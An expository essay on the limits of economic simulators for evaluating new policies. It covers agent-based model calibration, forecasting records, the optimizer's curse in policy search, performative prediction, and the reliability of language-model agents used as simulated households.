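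A change of regime gives better evidence. In *A Little Bit of Evidence on the Natural Rate Hypothesis* (1978), Sargent and Salih Neftci found that the rule for US money growth changed in 1965, and tested whether equations like models A and B changed with it. The equation like model B did. If it had stayed the same, a shift that large would have appeared by chance only 0.2 percent of the time. For the equation like model A, the figure was 6.2 percent, just above the conventional cut-off of 5 percent. Monthly data from 1919 to 1940 gave similar results.

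Sargent called this evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular", which seems right. Both equations would have failed with a cut-off of 10 percent, and neither would be a safe basis for policy.

### Why detail makes the problem worse

US quarterly data since 1950 provide about 300 observations, all from one history. A detailed simulator may have hundreds of adjustable rules. If only 20 of them are in doubt and each has two plausible forms, there are more than a million possible versions of the simulator. If the data rule out 99.9 percent of those versions, about 1,000 are left.

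The 300 observations also provide less information than 300 independent ones would, because each quarter resembles the one before and the series covers only a few policy regimes. The series contains no evidence about some rules, such as a rule for how firms respond when the average tariff passes 10 percent.

Agent-based models are especially prone to this problem because a modeller who drops the assumption that people choose the best available plan can replace it with any of countless rules of thumb. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) discuss the common objection that such models have enough parameters to match almost any pattern. They accept that reproducing general patterns, such as booms and busts, is a weak test.

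### How modellers calibrate an agent-based model

Modellers can take some parameters straight from data. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) gives the example of how much sellers cut the asking price of a flat that has been on the market for two months. Modellers have to infer other parameters by running the simulator and comparing its output with the real economy.

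Consider an invented labour market in which each worker loses their job with probability $s$ each month and each unemployed person finds one with probability $f$. Unemployment settles at $s/(s+f)$. The modeller doesn't know $s$ or $f$, but knows that unemployment has averaged 5 percent. A simple Bayesian calibration has four steps:

1. Draw thousands of pairs of $s$ and $f$ from a prior distribution, which describes the values that seemed plausible before looking at the data.
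2. Run the simulator with each pair and record a summary statistic, here average unemployment.
3. Measure how far each result is from 5 percent.
4. Keep the pairs that come close. They approximate the posterior distribution, which describes the values that remain plausible.

This procedure works without a formula for the probability of the data given the parameters. Ordinary Bayesian methods need that formula, and nobody can write it down for a large agent-based model. But the procedure is slow, because the modeller throws most of the runs away.

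A newer method, neural posterior estimation, learns from every run. The modeller trains a neural network $q_\phi$ on pairs of parameters $\theta$ and simulated output $x$, choosing the network's weights $\phi$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q_\phi(\theta \mid x)\big] .$$

The loss is small when the network gives a high probability to the parameters that produced each output. The modeller then enters the real data and gets a distribution of plausible parameters. If the real data look unlike any of the simulated output, the network has to extrapolate, and the distribution may be unreliable.

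In the labour market example, either method keeps every pair in which $f$ is 19 times $s$. The table shows three of these pairs. The last column gives unemployment after a lockdown that stops all hiring for three months.

| Monthly job loss | Monthly job finding | Average unemployment | Average job search | After the lockdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 5% | 5.3 months | 7.8% |
| 1.5% | 28.5% | 5% | 3.5 months | 9.2% |
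| 2% | 38% | 5% | 2.6 months | 10.6% |

Data on individuals can distinguish between these simulators. If a survey shows that unemployed people search for 5.3 months on average, only the first row fits. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona think modellers often overlook the choice of summary statistics, although it strongly affects which parameters they can identify.

In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues used neural methods to calibrate a successor to Poledna and colleagues' model for 38 countries. They adjusted seven parameters to match the average growth rates of five series, including output and investment, between 1990 and 2013.

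Four of the parameters are numbers between 0 and 1 that govern firms' production plans. The Austrian data left little uncertainty about two of them, but reduced the uncertainty about the other two by only about 40 to 50 percent. Those two describe how far a shortage of workers or equipment limits a firm's plans.

The remaining three parameters are switches. Wiese and colleagues chose the settings that best predicted past GDP growth, which left all three off in every country. One switch lets a firm's own costs affect its prices. With it off, a firm that pays a tariff on imported parts cannot pass the cost on directly, and its prices can only follow a general inflation forecast. Turning this switch off may have improved the fit to 1990–2013, but it would be a serious flaw in a simulation of the 2025 tariffs, because US producers did pass on the higher cost of imported parts.

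### The forecasting record

Poledna and colleagues' model has one simulated person for each of Austria's 8.8 million inhabitants, along with firms in 62 industries. Tax rates, the number of firms and the inputs each industry needs come from official statistics. The researchers started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019 and forecast up to three years ahead.

At three years, the agent-based model's errors for GDP were 49 percent smaller than a VAR's, but a gap of that size could easily have arisen by chance. At every horizon, its errors differed by less than 6 percent from those of a much simpler model that predicts GDP growth from its last value, and by less than 9 percent from those of a DSGE model. *Economic Forecasting with an Agent-Based Model* (Poledna, Miess and Hommes, 2020), an earlier version of the study, claimed that the model could "significantly outperform" VAR and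 DSGE models in the long run. The published version claims only that it can compete with them.

The simulator probably matches the simple model closely because its firms and households forecast output with the same type of rule. Poledna and colleagues explain that these expectations drive much of the simulated growth over two to three years. An accurate GDP forecast is therefore weak evidence that the simulator's many other rules are right.

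The test period included the euro area's debt crisis but hardly tested the model on a new policy. Poledna and colleagues kept the rules for unemployment benefits and bank lending fixed because those rules had not changed. They also simulated Austria's 2020 lockdowns, and the results were close to the national accounts and to other institutions' forecasts. The match with the national accounts is encouraging, but agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence because forecasters often make the same mistakes, as they did in the inflation surge.

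Wiese and colleagues tested their recalibrated model from 20 starting dates between 2013 and 2017. Its typical GDP errors were 38 to 63 percent smaller than those of a simple model like the one above, while Poledna and colleagues' model did 3 to 12 percent worse. The new model beat Poledna's overall in 33 of the 38 countries. The result was less clear when they compared how probable each model had made the actual data before any calibration, with about 65 percent of comparisons favouring the new model.

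This test included some new regimes. Latvia adopted the euro in 2014 and Lithuania in 2015, the US raised tariffs in 2018, and the longest forecasts extended into the pandemic year 2020. But the headline results are medians over all countries and starting dates, so they would barely reflect a few enormous errors, which are the ones that matter most to someone simulating a new policy.

*Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (Jaraiz, 2026) uses a far smaller model, with about 2,000 simulated workers. Jaraiz estimated no parameters and took nearly all the model's data from a single input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other. In the model, new firms appear where demand goes unmet, and firms close when they run out of money.

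For Austria, the model's average error in forecasting the next year's growth was 0.42 percentage points in the five years that Jaraiz classifies as normal. Guessing 2 percent every time would have given an average error of 0.54 points. Over all nine years, the model's average error was 1.22 points, because it missed the effects of the debt crisis. A user can't tell beforehand whether the coming year will be normal. The model's forecasts for Germany were too high in every year, by 3.7 points on average.

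Jaraiz also tested the model on a policy with no precedent in its data by entering Austria's lockdown restrictions for each industry and the government's wage subsidies. In the first year, output fell by 4.6 percent in the model and 6.6 percent in reality. In the second year, it rose by 13.5 percent in the model but only 4.6 percent in reality. Jaraiz attributes the excessive rebound to the way firms in the model rush to meet unmet demand. That behaviour had caused little visible error in the forecasts for Austria's normal years, so their accuracy did not reveal the problem.

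### Can many small facts remove the wrong models?

An agent-based model that must match firm sizes, household wealth and trade between industries all at once has much less freedom than one that must match only GDP. Defenders of these models reasonably make this point when critics say the models can fit anything. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona add that data on individuals let modellers observe behaviour they would otherwise have to assume, and that modellers can drop assumptions that do not improve the fit.

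The survey of job searches shows how a fact can rule out a wrong model, but this works only if the rival models disagree about that fact. Jaraiz's model produces a realistic mix of firm sizes for Austria without being fitted to them. In the model, 87.6 percent of firms have fewer than ten employees, compared with 87.4 percent in the official data. Yet the same model predicted a rebound almost three times too large. For Germany, it put the share of these small firms at 88.3 percent, against an actual 82.0 percent, which is a fairly good match for a model that overstated growth so badly.

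Many facts from the same regime can also give false confidence. In Sargent's example, recording each firm's output separately would not help if all firms had the same expectations. But suppose a survey finds that some firms expected money to grow by 4 and others expected no growth. Model A predicts that the firms expecting 4 will produce less than the others, while model B predicts no difference. Detailed data can therefore distinguish the models if people already differ in what the policy will change. Children's wages provided this variation in the study of Mexico's school subsidy.

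Before collecting more data, a modeller can check whether the versions of the simulator that disagree about the policy also predict different results for that data. If they don't, the new data will make the simulator look more realistic without making its answer about the policy more reliable.

### Running every version that fits

When many versions fit the past data equally well, the modeller can run all of them under the new policy and report the range of results. This is called an ensemble. In the labour market example, the three versions put unemployment after the lockdown between 7.8 and 10.6 percent. Reporting that range is more honest than picking one version, and it gives the government a reason to pay for a survey of job searches.

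Wiese and colleagues do part of this by drawing the parameters for their 1,000 runs from the posterior distribution. They average the runs to produce a forecast, but someone choosing a policy would also want to see how much the runs differ. That spread reflects only uncertainty about the parameters they varied, and leaves out uncertainty about rules that are the same in every run.

All three versions of the labour market assume that people keep losing their jobs at the usual rate during the lockdown. If job losses double, unemployment reaches 10.6 to 16.0 percent. If a wage subsidy prevents all job losses, unemployment stays at 5 percent. Trying more pairs of $s$ and $f$ that fit the past would not reveal either possibility, because every version would still make the same mistaken assumption about job losses.

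Different research teams can share assumptions too. Jaraiz notes that the small model and Poledna and colleagues' very large one both forecast Austrian growth competitively, although they use very different rules for expectations, prices and new firms. Jaraiz concludes that most of the accuracy comes from the input-output data they share. If so, their agreement should count as closer to one piece of evidence than two.

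Both models also assume that industries combine labour, equipment and materials in fixed proportions. This may be harmless in a normal year, but when an input runs short, it can turn a modest predicted loss into a catastrophic one, as with Germany's gas. A hundred simulators that treated gas as irreplaceable could all have predicted a disaster that did not happen. The government would have learned more from adding one simulator in which gas was slightly replaceable than from adding another hundred of the same kind.

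## When the simulator is used to choose policy

A government can use a simulator to evaluate a policy it already has in mind, or to search many policies for the one with the best simulated result. In a search, a policy can rank first because it is good or because the simulator overestimates how well it would work.

In the tariff revenue example, a line fitted to tariffs of 0 to 5 percent implies that revenue keeps rising with the rate. A government that used this model to find the tariff that raises the most revenue would get the highest rate it was willing to consider, which is also where the model is most wrong.

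### The best-looking policy out of a hundred

Suppose a government simulates 100 policies, none of which would actually change GDP. The simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 percent of GDP. The government adopts the policy with the highest estimate. On average that estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(e_1, \dots, e_{100})\big] \approx 2.5 ,$$

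where $e_i$ is the error for policy $i$. The government expects GDP to rise by about 2.5 percent and gets nothing.

This happens even though the simulator's errors cancel out across the 100 policies. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the problem its name and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. With three worthless options and errors of 1, the best estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. The problem shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. In a 2007 correction to their own simulation, Smith and Winkler put the average disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. (They had originally reported 0.22 and 0.00, so the curse was worse than they first thought.)

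Now suppose that 50 of the 100 policies are familiar, with a typical error of 0.5, and 50 are new, with a typical error of 2. All 100 still have no effect. On average, the highest estimate is 1.1 percent among the familiar policies and 4.5 percent among the new ones. A familiar policy has the highest estimate of all 100 in only about two of every million searches.

Even if every familiar policy actually raised GDP by 1 percent, the search would still pick a worthless new one more than 99 times out of 100, because the simulator predicts the effects of new policies less accurately.

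### Taxes found by trial and error

The best-known attempt to search for policy in this way is the AI Economist, a system for designing income taxes. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a small artificial world in which simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade, and build houses. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a reward, at two levels:

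1. Each worker learns to earn as much as possible after tax for as little labour as possible.
2. A planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.
3. The workers adapt to the new rates.
4. The planner adjusts the rates to increase social welfare, for example the product of equality and productivity, and the process repeats.

The learned taxes beat a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez by 16 percent on the trade-off between equality and productivity. They had a higher top rate and larger subsidies for low incomes. A new version from 2021 compared billions of designs in economies of 4 or 10 workers, and the gain was 12 percent in one of the four-worker economies. The system also found the known best tax in a simple economy where Saez's formula is correct. That is good evidence that the search works, but it does little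 to show whether the simulated economy is realistic.

The 2020 study also tested a learned tax on paid human participants recruited online. The trade-off between equality and productivity was similar to that under the Saez tax, so the 16 percent advantage from the simulation did not carry over. The learned tax did better on a second measure, which gives more weight to people with low incomes. The search may have favoured taxes that suited quirks of the simulated workers, but one experiment can't show whether this or some other difference between simulated and real people explains the lost advantage. The experiment also did not test the tax in a real economy.

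Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their framework "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the simulated workers adapt to every tax. This is true inside the simulation, where workers can even shift income between years to avoid tax, but they can respond only in ways the designers gave them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways outside the modelled actions. If real high earners can move abroad and simulated ones can't, a search for the best tax will make a high top tax rate look better than it is.

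The researchers did not intend these taxes for real economies. They described a follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), as a proof of concept and did not endorse its policies for actual use.

Later projects have used language models in the search. In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models play the workers, and in *TaxAgent* (2025) they play the households and also set the taxes. Both projects judge a tax by how the simulated population fares. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) has language models choose policy in DSGE models. It reports checks that the simulators run as intended, but the tables for its main policy results still contain placeholders. The 2020 experiment with people therefore remains the most informative check on this approach, and its result was mixed.

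### Making the search more cautious

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what seemed plausible before the simulation. If true policy effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the simulator's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best guess is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2} \times \text{estimate}.$$

A modeller who thinks $\tau$ is 0.5 would halve the estimates for the familiar policies and cut those for the new ones to 6 percent of their original size. The table shows the result for the best-looking policy of each kind.

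| | Familiar | New |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| After shrinking | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Estimate minus 2 typical errors | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Estimate minus 3 typical errors | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| True effect | 0 | 0 |

The familiar policy now looks better, but its estimate is still too high because the modeller was wrong about $\tau$. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis would help by estimating $\tau$ from the results. Here the familiar estimates vary by 0.5, which the simulator's errors alone would produce, so the analysis would estimate that the policies hardly differ and shrink all the estimates almost to zero. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a 2007 paper that proposed much the same remedy independently of Smith and Winkler.

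Another remedy is to penalise policies that are far from the data. The last rows but one of the table subtract a multiple of the typical error from each estimate. Subtracting 2 typical errors isn't enough, because the new policy still wins. Subtracting 3 makes both policies look worse than doing nothing, which is correct. The penalty has to grow with the size of the search. Among a billion policies with independent errors, the highest estimate would be about 6 standard deviations too high. (The AI Economist's designs resemble one another, so their errors overlap and the effect would be smaller.)

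Both remedies require an estimate of how wrong the simulator is about new policies. A holdout test measures the simulator's error only for policies like those in the past data. A policy's distance from that data can serve as a rough substitute for the estimate, but a heavy penalty on distance also rules out new policies that would have worked. Neither remedy corrects a mistake that affects every policy equally.

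A small trial avoids the first of these problems. If the government picks the policy that does best in the simulator and then tests it on randomly chosen people or places, the trial gives a new estimate that played no part in the choice. But the estimate is biased upward again if the government tries ten policies and keeps the one with the best trial result. If the trials have a typical error of 0.5 percentage points, the best of ten worthless policies will appear, on average, to produce a gain of about 0.8 percent.

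Trials also miss effects that appear only at full scale. A school subsidy in a few villages won't change the wages of educated workers across the country, but a national one might.

### When people respond to the prediction

Suppose that 6 percent of a group of borrowers would default on their loans at the normal interest rate. A bank charges them more if it predicts more defaults, and the higher payments push some of them into default. Each percentage point of predicted defaults adds half a point to actual defaults. The bank predicts 6 percent and sees 9. It refits its model, predicts 9 and sees 10.5. The predictions eventually settle at 12 percent, where they exactly match the actual default rate.

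Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this situation in general. The data that a model meets after its release depend on the model's own parameters $\theta$, so they write the distribution of the data as $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Refitting means choosing the parameters that would have worked best on the data produced by the previous version:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta),$$

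where $\ell$ is the size of the miss on a case $Z$. A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged, as with the bank's prediction of 12 percent.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting settles at a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta} .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss $\ell$, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Under this condition, each refit changes the model less than the one before. For the bank, which uses squared errors, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so $\varepsilon$ must be below 1. It is 0.5, so successive refits change the prediction by 3, 1.5 and 0.75 points. If each predicted point added 1.2 points of actual defaults, the predictions would go from 6 to 13.2 to 21.8 and keep climbing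 until the bank stopped lending.

In other cases refitting goes back and forth forever. Suppose an app predicts whether a road will be clear. If the app predicts a clear road, everyone takes it and it jams, but if the app predicts a jam, everyone avoids the road and it stays clear. A model refitted to the latest day will therefore always be wrong the next day. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that refitting settles in a wider range of cases when the model is also fitted to data from earlier rounds. For the road, this would pull the prediction towards a 50 percent chance of a jam.

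### A stable model can still be a bad one

The bank's model correctly predicts a 12 percent default rate, but half of those defaults happen because of its predictions. If the bank ignored the model and charged everyone the normal rate, only 6 percent of borrowers would default.

A stable model may not even have the smallest prediction error. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, two groups of pupils are the same size, and without predictions 60 percent of one and 40 percent of the other would pass an exam. Predictions above 50 percent encourage pupils and lower ones discourage them, so the actual pass rate rises or falls by 0.2 percentage points for each point the prediction is above or below 50 percent.

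Refitting settles at predictions of 62.5 and 37.5 percent, which match the actual pass rates. Yet predictions of 66.7 and 33.3 percent would have a slightly smaller average squared error, even though the actual pass rates would then be 63.3 and 36.7 percent. The exaggerated predictions move both pass rates further from 50 percent, which makes individual pupils' results easier to predict. A school that cared only about prediction error would choose the exaggerated model and further lower the second group's pass rate.

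If people respond only weakly to predictions, the stable model is close to the one with the smallest error, and Perdomo and colleagues give a limit on the distance between them. With stronger responses, the two models can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which refitting settles on the model with the *largest* error, even though $\varepsilon$ is below the threshold. In another example, the stable model can be arbitrarily bad.

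A government that searches for policies and then refits its simulator will correct only some of the simulator's errors. If it tries a policy that the simulator overrates, refitting to the disappointing result will correct the error. But the government will never try the policies that the simulator underrates, so those errors stay. The theory also assumes that releasing the same model twice produces the same data, which is unlikely if the economy has changed in the meantime.

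### Mortgage models that left out what lenders knew

Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, using simulated borrowers who changed details such as their number of credit lines to get a better score. In the US mortgage market, lenders changed their behaviour too.

A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has a reason to check whether the borrower's job is secure or the house is overvalued. After 2000, lenders increasingly sold subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers) to investors, who saw only recorded facts such as the credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Lenders then had less reason to check anything else, so more of the bad risks got loans among borrowers with the same recorded facts.

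In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold fewer of their loans. They then used it to predict defaults within two years on later loans. For loans made in 2004, 13.9 percent of borrowers defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than the model predicted. The table shows the model's average underprediction, in percentage points, for loans made in 2005 and 2006.

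| Model | 2005 loans | 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 1997–2000 | 14.7 | 25.5 |
| Refitted every year | 8.3 | 15.1 |
| Refitted, with later house prices known | 4.9 | 6.1 |

Refitting reduced the errors but never eliminated them. Falling house prices explain about half of the remaining error, but they can't explain the errors for loans made up to 2004, because prices did not fall in the two years after those loans were made.

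Other evidence fits the change in lending. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3 percent of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent in 2006. Prediction errors were larger for borrowers with low credit scores and, from 2003, for those with little documentation, for whom unrecorded information matters most. When Rajan and colleagues fitted a model to the earliest loans and tested it on poorly documented loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was close to zero. The published version (2015) concludes that lenders came to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors.

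Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, dispute that this is the main cause. Using data on millions of mortgages of all kinds from 2004 to 2016, they found that a model fitted to 2006 loans underpredicted defaults on 2007 loans by 37 percent for house purchases and 52 percent for refinancing. Giving the model the actual later path of house prices, unemployment and interest rates cut these errors to 12 and 32 percent. But models also failed after 2008, when private firms had almost stopped packaging mortgages for investors. A model fitted to 2009 loans overpredicted defaults on 2015 purchase loans by 42 percent, even when given the later economic conditions. Random forests usually did worse than the standard model.

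Kiefer and Mayock show that default models can fail without the change in lending that Rajan and colleagues describe. They don't show that the change was harmless during the boom, and their data start too late to explain the errors on loans from 2001 to 2003. Both causes probably contributed. The two teams also disagree about whether a longer history would help. Rajan and colleagues warn that it may make predictions worse by mixing regimes, while Kiefer and Mayock found that using data from good and bad years together usually made the standard model more stable but made little difference to the random forest.

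### Epidemic projections during Covid-19

On 16 March 2020, epidemiologists at Imperial College London projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and people did not change their behaviour. A week later the British government announced a lockdown. Deaths in the first wave were far lower, but this doesn't show the projection was wrong, because its conditions, which the researchers themselves had called unlikely, were not met.

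Behaviour can strongly affect how far an epidemic spreads. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others at first. If contacts stay normal, infections keep growing until 60 percent of people are immune. If people cut their contacts by 60 percent when they hear about rising deaths, each case infects only one other and growth stops with hardly anyone immune. A simulator fitted to the first few weeks would leave out this response and predict too many infections. One fitted to the cautious period would predict too few, because it would miss the next wave when people started meeting again.

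The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone location data to compare visits to American businesses in neighbouring areas with different restrictions in spring 2020. Visits fell by about 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 points. The decline began before the orders and was closely related to the number of local deaths. A simulator that attributed the whole decline to the orders would have overstated their effect more than eightfold. The study can't show how much of the voluntary response was due to published projections and how much to news of deaths.

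### Can a public forecast be correct?

If people respond to a forecast, publishing it may make it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied that a forecaster can allow for the response. Let $P$ be the published forecast and $R(P)$ what happens after people hear it. A correct public forecast is a number $P^*$ for which

$$R(P^*) = P^* .$$

Such a number exists if the possible values are bounded and the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast changes the outcome only slightly.

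Suppose that an epidemic would cause 90,000 infections next month if no forecast were published, and that every 1,000 infections in a published forecast make people careful enough to prevent 500. If the health ministry forecasts 90,000, there will be 45,000 infections, half the number forecast. If it forecasts 60,000, people's caution will prevent 30,000 infections and the forecast will be correct. The road app has no forecast that would remain correct after publication if it can only predict "clear" or "jammed", because the drivers' response jumps between the two extremes.

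The forecaster has to know how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that forecasters may never learn this, so a correct forecast can exist that nobody is able to find. In Palacio-Vera's model, people revise their expectations after each mistake, and correct forecasts are possible in some cases even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe them. This works when enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a road they expect to be busy. When nearly everyone copies everyone else, as in a bank run, a forecast can come true because people fully believe it.

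*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast in a whole economy may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data. This holds even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Even where a correct forecast exists, a false one may lead to a better outcome. In the epidemic example, the forecast of 60,000 infections proves accurate, while the false forecast of 90,000 leads to only 45,000. A health ministry that wanted fewer infections would be tempted to exaggerate, but people who noticed would soon stop believing its forecasts.

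## Simulated people built from language models

To predict how people will respond to something new, a forecaster could ask a language model, a neural network trained to predict text, to play those people. Researchers now use such models as the households, workers and firms in agent-based simulators, instead of writing their decision rules by hand.

### How a simulated household decides

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, describe a current system of this kind. Each simulated month has five steps:

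1. Every household has a short profile with a name, an age and an occupation. Ages follow the US census and wages follow US tax records.
2. The program writes a prompt with the profile, the household's income and savings, some of its memories, the price of goods, the unemployment rate and the interest rate.
3. The language model returns two numbers, the probability that the household works and the share of its money that it spends.
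4. The program adds up everyone's work to get the supply of goods, $G$, and everyone's spending to get demand, $D$.
5. Prices and wages move according to the gap between the two, and the new figures go into the next month's prompts.

The gap is

$$\hat\varphi = \frac{D-G}{\max(D,G)} .$$

If households want 110 units and only 100 are for sale, the gap is 0.09. Prices and wages then rise by a random amount, with an upper limit proportional to the gap.

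The language model controls only part of the economy in EconAI. Fixed formulas set production, taxes and interest rates, and another formula adjusts the households' answers so that gloomy households spend less and work more when confidence is low. A modeller could describe a tariff in the prompt, but prices respond only to the gap between demand and supply, so the modeller would also have to write a rule for how the tariff raises prices.

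In *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026), the firm and the government also follow rules, but the households exchange opinions about the economy. *AgentEconomist* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from survey profiles of real US households, and wages and employment emerge from a simulated labour market.

### Why text might help with a new policy

Recent US economic data contain little evidence about high tariffs. The text used to train a language model covers much more, including life in the 1930s, hyperinflation in other countries and arguments about policies that no government ever adopted. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) argues that statistical models extrapolate poorly when a policy is new, and that language models have picked up patterns of human reasoning that could replace hand-written rules.

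Marschak could predict the effect of an untried tax because he saw that buyers would treat it like a price rise. A language model can often make a similar connection from a description of a policy, even if nobody has fitted a rule for that policy.

There is some evidence that language models can predict how households respond to new conditions. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 32 prediction tasks from six US household surveys. In 14 of the tasks, the household faces a policy change, a shock such as a job loss, or a hypothetical scenario. On the numerical tasks among these 14, Claude Fable 5.1, with no training on the tasks, had errors 13.6 percent smaller than those of a forecast that assumed no household would respond. Gradient-boosted trees did better, with errors about 21 percent smaller, but they had learned from other households'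 answers to the same questions, which a government would not have for a new policy.

However, the real policies in these tasks include the US tax rebates of 2001 and the stimulus payments of 2008. Economists have written extensively about both, so a language model may have learned the average response from their papers.

A language model may also depend on conventional statistical estimates. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, built one to predict which flexible workers in China enrol in a pension. Its predictions improved mainly through filtering the training examples and adding hints to the prompt, including local pension rules and effects estimated with an ordinary statistical model. Those effects are reduced-form relationships, and a new pension rule could change them.

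### Wrong answers, too little variety and sensitivity to wording

A language model imitates what people have written, which can differ from what they would do. One of Huang and colleagues' tasks is to predict what share of a permanent 10 percent rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household said 5 percent, but three leading models predicted 30 to 40 percent. The models may be imitating economics texts, since the theory that Lucas used implies that households spend most of a permanent rise. Households might also spend more than they said they would. The models' overestimates were largest on the policy tasks, so a simulator built from these models would tend to exaggerate a policy's effects.

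Simulated people also vary too little. In another task, half of a group of unemployed workers were still unemployed a month later, but the three models predicted this for 94 to 100 percent of them. That may well be the best single guess for most of these workers, but a simulator that applies it to 1,000 of them will have 940 to 1,000 out of work instead of 500. Drawing each outcome at random from predicted probabilities would help if the probabilities are right.

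Real people also learn from living under a new policy. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026), a blueprint for economic world models, points out that the language model inside these simulations stays fixed, so agents do not acquire lasting new strategies. A simulated importer would not, for example, spend three years learning ways around a tariff, as a real one might.

The way a prompt is written can greatly change how simulated people behave. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. The agent's profile described it as strategic and keen to maximise its own payoff. Putting that profile in a different format, with the same meaning, changed the cooperation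 rate of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, by 76 percentage points, but changed another model's rate by only 1 point. A modeller simulating a tariff also has to describe it in words, and results from a single description can't show how much of the response is due to the tariff and how much to the phrasing.

### Digital twins

Some researchers build an agent, which they call a digital twin, from one real person's answers and check whether it answers new questions as that person does. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a well-known study that based its twins on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people.

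People don't always answer the same question the same way twice, so that study divided each twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80 percent of their answers two weeks later and the twin matches 68 percent, the twin scores 0.85. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the interview-based twins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, compared with 0.74 for agents that had only demographic details. On economic games, which are closer to the decisions in an economic simulator, the interview-based twins scored 0.66.

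Other twins gained less from personal data. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which used older models, twins built from a person's full survey record had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins given only demographic details. The average answers of twins and people differed significantly on 105 of 164 outcomes, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) used the same collection of surveys with a small, newer model, GPT-5.4 nano. When a program first selected the past answers relevant to each question, the share of exactly correct predictions rose from 57.3 to 62.3 percent.

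A low average error can hide the lack of variety, because an agent that gives everyone the typical answer is seldom far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that many models' personality predictions stayed close to typical answers, even for people with unusually high or low scores. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) argues for testing personas on held-out answers from the people they represent. This is a good test, but like any holdout test under one set of conditions, it can't show whether a persona's answers will change when the real person's do.

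### When the model already knows what happened

Suppose a researcher uses a language model to simulate American households in November 2008. The simulated households cut their spending and a recession follows, as in the historical record. The model's training text described that recession in detail, which may be why the households were cautious. That text will not describe the effects of a tariff that begins next year.

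A common precaution is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether this works. They gave a language model three economic statistics, asked for a forecast one year ahead, and then repeated the request with only the dates changed. The table shows one such pair.

| | Real date | Fake date |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date of the forecast | 15 November 2008 | 15 February 2030 |
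| Latest outside knowledge allowed | 15 November 2005 | 15 November 2005 |
| Federal Reserve interest rate | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Inflation over the past year | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Usual interpretation | A recession is starting | Inflation is the bigger risk |

All three models in the study predicted lower growth, inflation and interest rates for the real date. The two sets of forecasts should have been similar if the models had followed the instruction.

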